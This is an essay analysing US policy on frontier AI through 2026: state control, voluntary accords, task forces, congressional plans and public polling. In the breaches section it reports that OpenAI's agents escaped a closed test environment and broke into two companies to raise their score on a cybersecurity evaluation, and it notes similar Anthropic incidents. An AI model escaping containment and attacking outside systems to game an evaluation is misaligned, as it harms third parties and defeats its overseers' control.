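The Cairo Review argues that by withholding the model, Anthropic conceded the central premise of state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. This slightly overstates the concession. Anthropic accepted that somebody should restrict such a model, but it did so itself without waiting for a government. People who agree with that restriction can still disagree about whether companies or governments should impose future ones.

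The administration seems to have been divided about its new role. The White House withdrew a planned executive order in late May and issued a slightly different version in June. The Commerce Department announced on a web page that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but soon took the page down. Under the final order, companies that give federal agencies early access to a model get confidentiality protections, and the agencies assess the model against classified benchmarks.

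The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials now expect early access and regular consultation before every major launch. Developers need the government's help with chips, electricity and permits, so they have good reasons to agree even though no law requires them to.

Anthropic's warning is hard to separate from the military's wishes because both came from Mythos's ability to find software flaws, which is dangerous in a criminal's hands and valuable to an intelligence agency. By early June, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Thirty days of early access would be equally useful to an agency that wanted to check a model for dangers and to one that wanted to use it before anyone else.

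### Why officials could act on Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest case of the government taking authority over a release from a company. Officials were responding to a report that described a specific way around one product's safeguards. Export controls already gave them a suitable legal power, and they could reverse the decision within weeks once Anthropic had addressed their concerns. By contrast, a forecast that AI may kill everyone within ten years does not identify a product that officials could suspend or a fault that a company could fix.

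The directive restricted access to finished models, so it did not stop Anthropic or its competitors from training the next ones. The Cairo Review describes how the company, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision. It predicts that such crises will extend state control further than legislation does, and says cloud providers may become informal regulators, since Amazon had reportedly raised the alarm.

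This fits the soft nationalization thesis well. But if officials gain power through separate emergencies, that power covers only the product in question and lasts only as long as the emergency.

### Nationalization in a draft bill

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as early contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

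That reading seems right, since a draft isn't binding and the phrase leaves the other measures open. But the draft is unusual among official texts from these years because it links a change of ownership to a level of AI ability. Bernie Sanders's bill would also change who owns AI companies, but he based it mainly on the public's claim to the material used to train the models. Blackburn's phrase could matter more in a crisis, because officials in a hurry often use a plan that has already been written.

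### Breaches, and a letter from the staff

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and OpenAI paused some of its model training. Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models soon afterward.

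OpenAI therefore paused part of its work without waiting for competitors, which the theory of shared hazards seems to rule out. It probably did so for two reasons. The breach threatened OpenAI in particular, since victims could sue it and customers could leave, whereas a global catastrophe would hurt every developer. The pause was also temporary, so it did little to weaken OpenAI's competitive position. A company that pauses to fix its own fault may still refuse to pause over a danger that its competitors would create anyway.

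The same month, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." It had more than 1,200 signatures when Axios reported on it and later reached about 1,400. The signers asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure."

The employees were making the replacement argument themselves, and they concluded that the government should change what competitors would do. They did not ask it to take over the companies. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Someone who agrees with Zhao has a reason to distrust a state project built to beat China.

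The letter was at most partly a protest against management. Altman said OpenAI had helped word it and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. His support made the request harder to dismiss as the view of a few worried employees, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence of what staff would say against their employer's wishes.

No binding federal rule followed that summer. Axios mentions the fear of losing to China and the amount of money at stake as obstacles. About 40 percent of the value of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and the same shares made up a record one-third of American wealth.

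### Coxon's resignation and the Pentagon's reply

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that the post received more than 150 million views. Coxon had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He left two months before his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to speak out and had nothing to gain from a higher share price.

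Several senior people publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing center, saw a meaningful risk that people would soon lose control of AI for good. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. His account weakens the claim that only the least concerned people stay in AI companies, although he knows Anthropic better than other companies.

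Emil Michael, the official who had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, called the reaction a "doom loop." He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could limit the possible harm. Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI would kill all humans.

Michael's department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without Anthropic's limits, yet in his reply he rejected the warning from Anthropic's own researchers. A military can want more control over AI because the technology is useful, without believing that it might cause a catastrophe. Growth in state power is therefore poor evidence that officials have accepted the warnings.

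Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell." Representative Lori Trahan pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing frontier AI. The Next Web also describes a stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make developers stop their most advanced work until safety rules were in place. David Sacks, who led the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic's share sale had to wait until somebody investigated Coxon's claims, but the shares went on sale in November.

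These politicians had all seen the same warning, and none of them used it to argue for a state takeover.

### Amodei's essay and the accord

On September 12, shortly after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and working with other countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two steps, which depended on other companies or governments, remained proposals.

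One would expect this from companies that fear being replaced. A developer that lets in an outside evaluator gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it can keep training at full speed. It would lose much more by slowing down, unless everyone else slowed down too.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has described his approach as encouraging the industry to police itself. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that his administration was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

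The accord had no published timetable for some of its main steps until December 3, when officials met representatives of the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It would also announce how it planned to introduce internal controls.
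- By January 31, 2027, each company would have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each company would "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it was complying.

A company that hires its own auditor has some influence over how strict the audit is, as with California's private inspectors. The accord also sets no legal penalty for missing a deadline, which makes it weaker in that respect than Biden's order, which made reporting compulsory. It goes further than the order in asking companies to monitor their own systems continuously, including for attempts to access computer systems in unexpected ways.

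That last requirement describes what had happened in July. The accord sets no limit on speed, though the employees' letter and Amodei's essay had both asked for some way to slow down. It therefore seems to have been a response more to the breaches than to the warnings about superintelligence.

### A task force led by the intelligence director

On October 4, 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate his AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), Trump said the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious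 organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its report is due within 120 days, by February 1, 2027.

According to MeriTalk, Clayton said in a television interview on October 17 that he wanted a process for companies and agencies to share information about AI incidents quickly. MeriTalk also reports that the task force was considering whether to make reporting compulsory. Clayton cited a minor incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organizations fix their systems.

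Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This principle assumes that private companies will keep building and running the models, since a government that owned the developers would have to hold itself responsible. Clayton also said he did not want to hold companies back, so a recommendation to nationalize them or make them stop would be surprising.

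The Justice Department has set up its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes an October 13 memorandum that directs the task force to organize the department's civil and criminal AI cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group. The task force is also meant to stop foreign states, criminals and fraudsters from misusing AI, and to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation." The memorandum presents the main danger as other people misusing American technology, rather than AI companies losing control of their own models. That is a reason to protect the companies and prosecute their attackers, and the task force's duties reflect it.

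### What Democrats plan for 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control on January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that control will give them the power to demand documents and testimony. Before then, they got another warning when more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that staff increasingly doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful future models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

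Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, collected the reactions of four senators. Mark Kelly, like Daalder, compared AI to nuclear weapons, but he asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, whereas Daalder wanted public ownership. Brian Schatz thought waiting until the following year was indefensible, and Chris Van Hollen called on Congress to act. Bernie Sanders demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development.

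Bernie Sanders's emphasis shifted during the year. In June he proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. By early December he was calling AI development a national emergency and had proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He may still want both, but the ban reflects a different premise. Giving a public fund half the votes makes sense if the technology is valuable and its gains need to be shared. Who owns it matters much less if nobody can control it, as he was saying by December.

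The leading Democratic proposals are more modest. They include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some lawmakers also want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Independent evaluation would let outsiders regularly examine what companies are building, but it would change who decides on releases only if someone outside the company could block a model that failed.

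Democrats had not agreed on many of the details by December, including whether a federal law should override state laws and whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that they try to fit their proposals to the framework the White House had published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI. Using the framework would make a deal easier, but none of those aims directly addresses loss of control over AI.

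Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership. His platform included liability for developers and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. The former congressman Beto O'Rourke (2026), who supports that platform, reports that most of the incoming Democratic senators chose Schumer. Senators choose a leader for many reasons, so the vote is little evidence of their views on the ban.

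The presidency is a larger obstacle. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Investigations do not need his signature, and Democrats have already announced many. Hendrix and Jackson list recent plans to investigate Google's treatment of schools, the sale of surveillance tools to the Department of Homeland Security and the possible leak of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Few of these subjects bear on who should build frontier AI.

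Pressure for a halt is also coming from outside Congress. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign with a budget of at least $1 million to stop all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks a pause would give a slow Congress enough time to write good laws.

### Who Americans want in charge

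In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of Americans said AI development was "too fast," 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow." The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China, the reason Trump usually gives for not slowing AI development.

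The best evidence on who Americans think should make the decisions is Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults taken between June 18 and 29, while Anthropic and the government were arguing over Fable 5. In a dispute over AI safety, 49 percent wanted the US government to have final authority and 15 percent wanted the companies to have it. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer. Eighty-one percent supported letting the government block the release of a risky system.

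Fewer people trusted the government's judgment. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. Some people apparently want the government to decide because it is the government, even if they do not expect it to judge well. This resembles Hegseth's argument about elected officials and suppliers.

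Respondents also distrusted the companies' motives. Only 9 percent thought AI companies proposed regulation out of a genuine wish to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they did it mainly for their own benefit. A company's warning may therefore persuade people that AI is dangerous but leave them doubting the company's preferred remedy.

Answers about ownership depend heavily on the wording. In a Verasight poll, 69 percent of respondents supported a law that would make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A CNBC poll, summarized by the polling newsletter Opinion Today, asked voters whether it was appropriate for the federal government to own part of US companies. In that poll, 19 percent said yes, 49 percent said no and 32 percent were undecided.

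Several differences could explain the 50-point gap. CNBC asked about companies in general, while Verasight asked about an unpopular industry. Respondents may also have taken a "fund owned by the American public" to mean money for themselves and "the federal government" to mean officials. Neither pollster asked whether the government should run an AI company or build frontier AI itself, so neither result shows support for nationalization.

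Distrust of large technology companies has grown. In June 2026, 52 percent of voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47 percent called big government the greater threat, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, 35 percent chose Big Tech and 58 percent chose big government. Most public warnings about frontier AI came during those seven years, but so did many other arguments about technology companies, and the question did not mention AI.

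Views of government also depend on who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively. The obvious explanation for the shift is that a Republican had become president. Support for government control may therefore change at the next election, but a law that transferred ownership would remain in force.

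### The experiment nobody seems to have run

These polls measure what people think after years of warnings, but not how the warnings changed their views. Comparing surveys from before and after a burst of alarming news offers a rough check. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI, and asked about 1,300 again in June and July. Between the two surveys, Anthropic announced Mythos, called for a global way to pause AI and lost access to Fable 5. The center's *AI W38 Topline* shows that the share answering "too little" rose from 65 to 68 percent.

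If the two groups were independent random samples, the margin of error on that change would be about 3.6 points, so the change may be due to chance. The share rose from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans and stayed at 61 percent among independents. The warnings may have had little effect on people who already wanted more regulation, or they may have had a larger effect that other news canceled out. An effect canceled out in this way would not show up in this kind of comparison.

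A proper test would randomly assign people to read a warning or something unrelated, then ask who should control frontier AI. No published experiment appears to have measured that choice. Verasight's survey included an experiment, but it varied the messenger. Half the respondents saw the stock transfer described as Bernie Sanders's proposal, and the other half saw the same proposal without his name.

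Naming him lowered support from 69 to 64 percent. Each group had about 845 people, and after allowing for Verasight's weighting, the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so the overall effect is uncertain. Among Republicans, support fell from 59 to 48 percent. If his name caused that drop, people judge a plan for AI partly by who proposes it, and a warning from an unpopular politician might turn some of them against the remedy he wants.

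The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Its question would need separate answers for the possible actors, such as a government project, private companies under stricter laws, several countries together, or nobody. With about 1,600 people in each group, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point change from Verasight's figure of 49 percent. Researchers could also compare a warning about theft by China with one about loss of control, since the first might increase support for a state project and the second for a halt.

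### Separating the causes

Warnings came so often in 2026 that many government decisions would have closely followed one by chance. Of the 241 days from April 7 to December 4, 130 fell within 30 days after one of five warnings: Anthropic's Mythos announcement on April 7, its call for a global pause mechanism on June 4, OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Amodei's essay on September 12 and the Axios report on November 24. An official who made a decision on a random day in that period would have had a 54 percent chance of seeming to respond to a recent warning, even without having read any.

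A better comparison is between two decisions by the same president. Trump revoked the reporting duty in January 2025, when the extinction statement was well over a year old and its signatories had not withdrawn it. In June 2026 he set up a process for the government to see new models early. He had general warnings available both times, but models could now break into well-defended systems, and after July they had done so without permission. This suggests that demonstrated abilities and incidents influenced his administration more than forecasts did.

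The comparison does not show whether the government acted because it feared those abilities or because it wanted to use them. By 2026 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were relying much more on frontier models, and competition with China gave them a reason to want early access whatever they thought about safety. The June order lets companies decline, so it does not cover dangerous models whose makers refuse to cooperate. An order written mainly for safety would probably cover them. But an administration that wanted only military use could have relied on contracts.

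Financial concerns help explain why most of the measures were voluntary. Associated Press reports that Trump sees the AI industry as a way to lift the stock market and compete with China. Strict limits on training could have lowered share prices shortly before the midterms, whereas the accord required little immediate sacrifice. Trump signed it five weeks before the vote, when 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. A president in that position would have wanted to do something visible even if he thought Coxon was wrong.

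Democrats' plans also have several causes. Before the December hearings, Congress was already investigating how advanced Nvidia chips might have reached China, and Senator Elizabeth Warren used the case to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves. Voters were also angry about data centers and worried about their jobs. A new AI law in 2027 might result as much from these concerns as from warnings about extinction.

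Historians could reconstruct what Roosevelt's officials learned from the MAUD report because the records became public. Similar records from 2026 might show what officials read before they issued the June order, why they restricted Fable 5, and whether anyone in the White House seriously considered taking over a developer. Starting in January, Democratic committee chairs can demand some of those documents, although the administration will probably try to withhold the classified ones.
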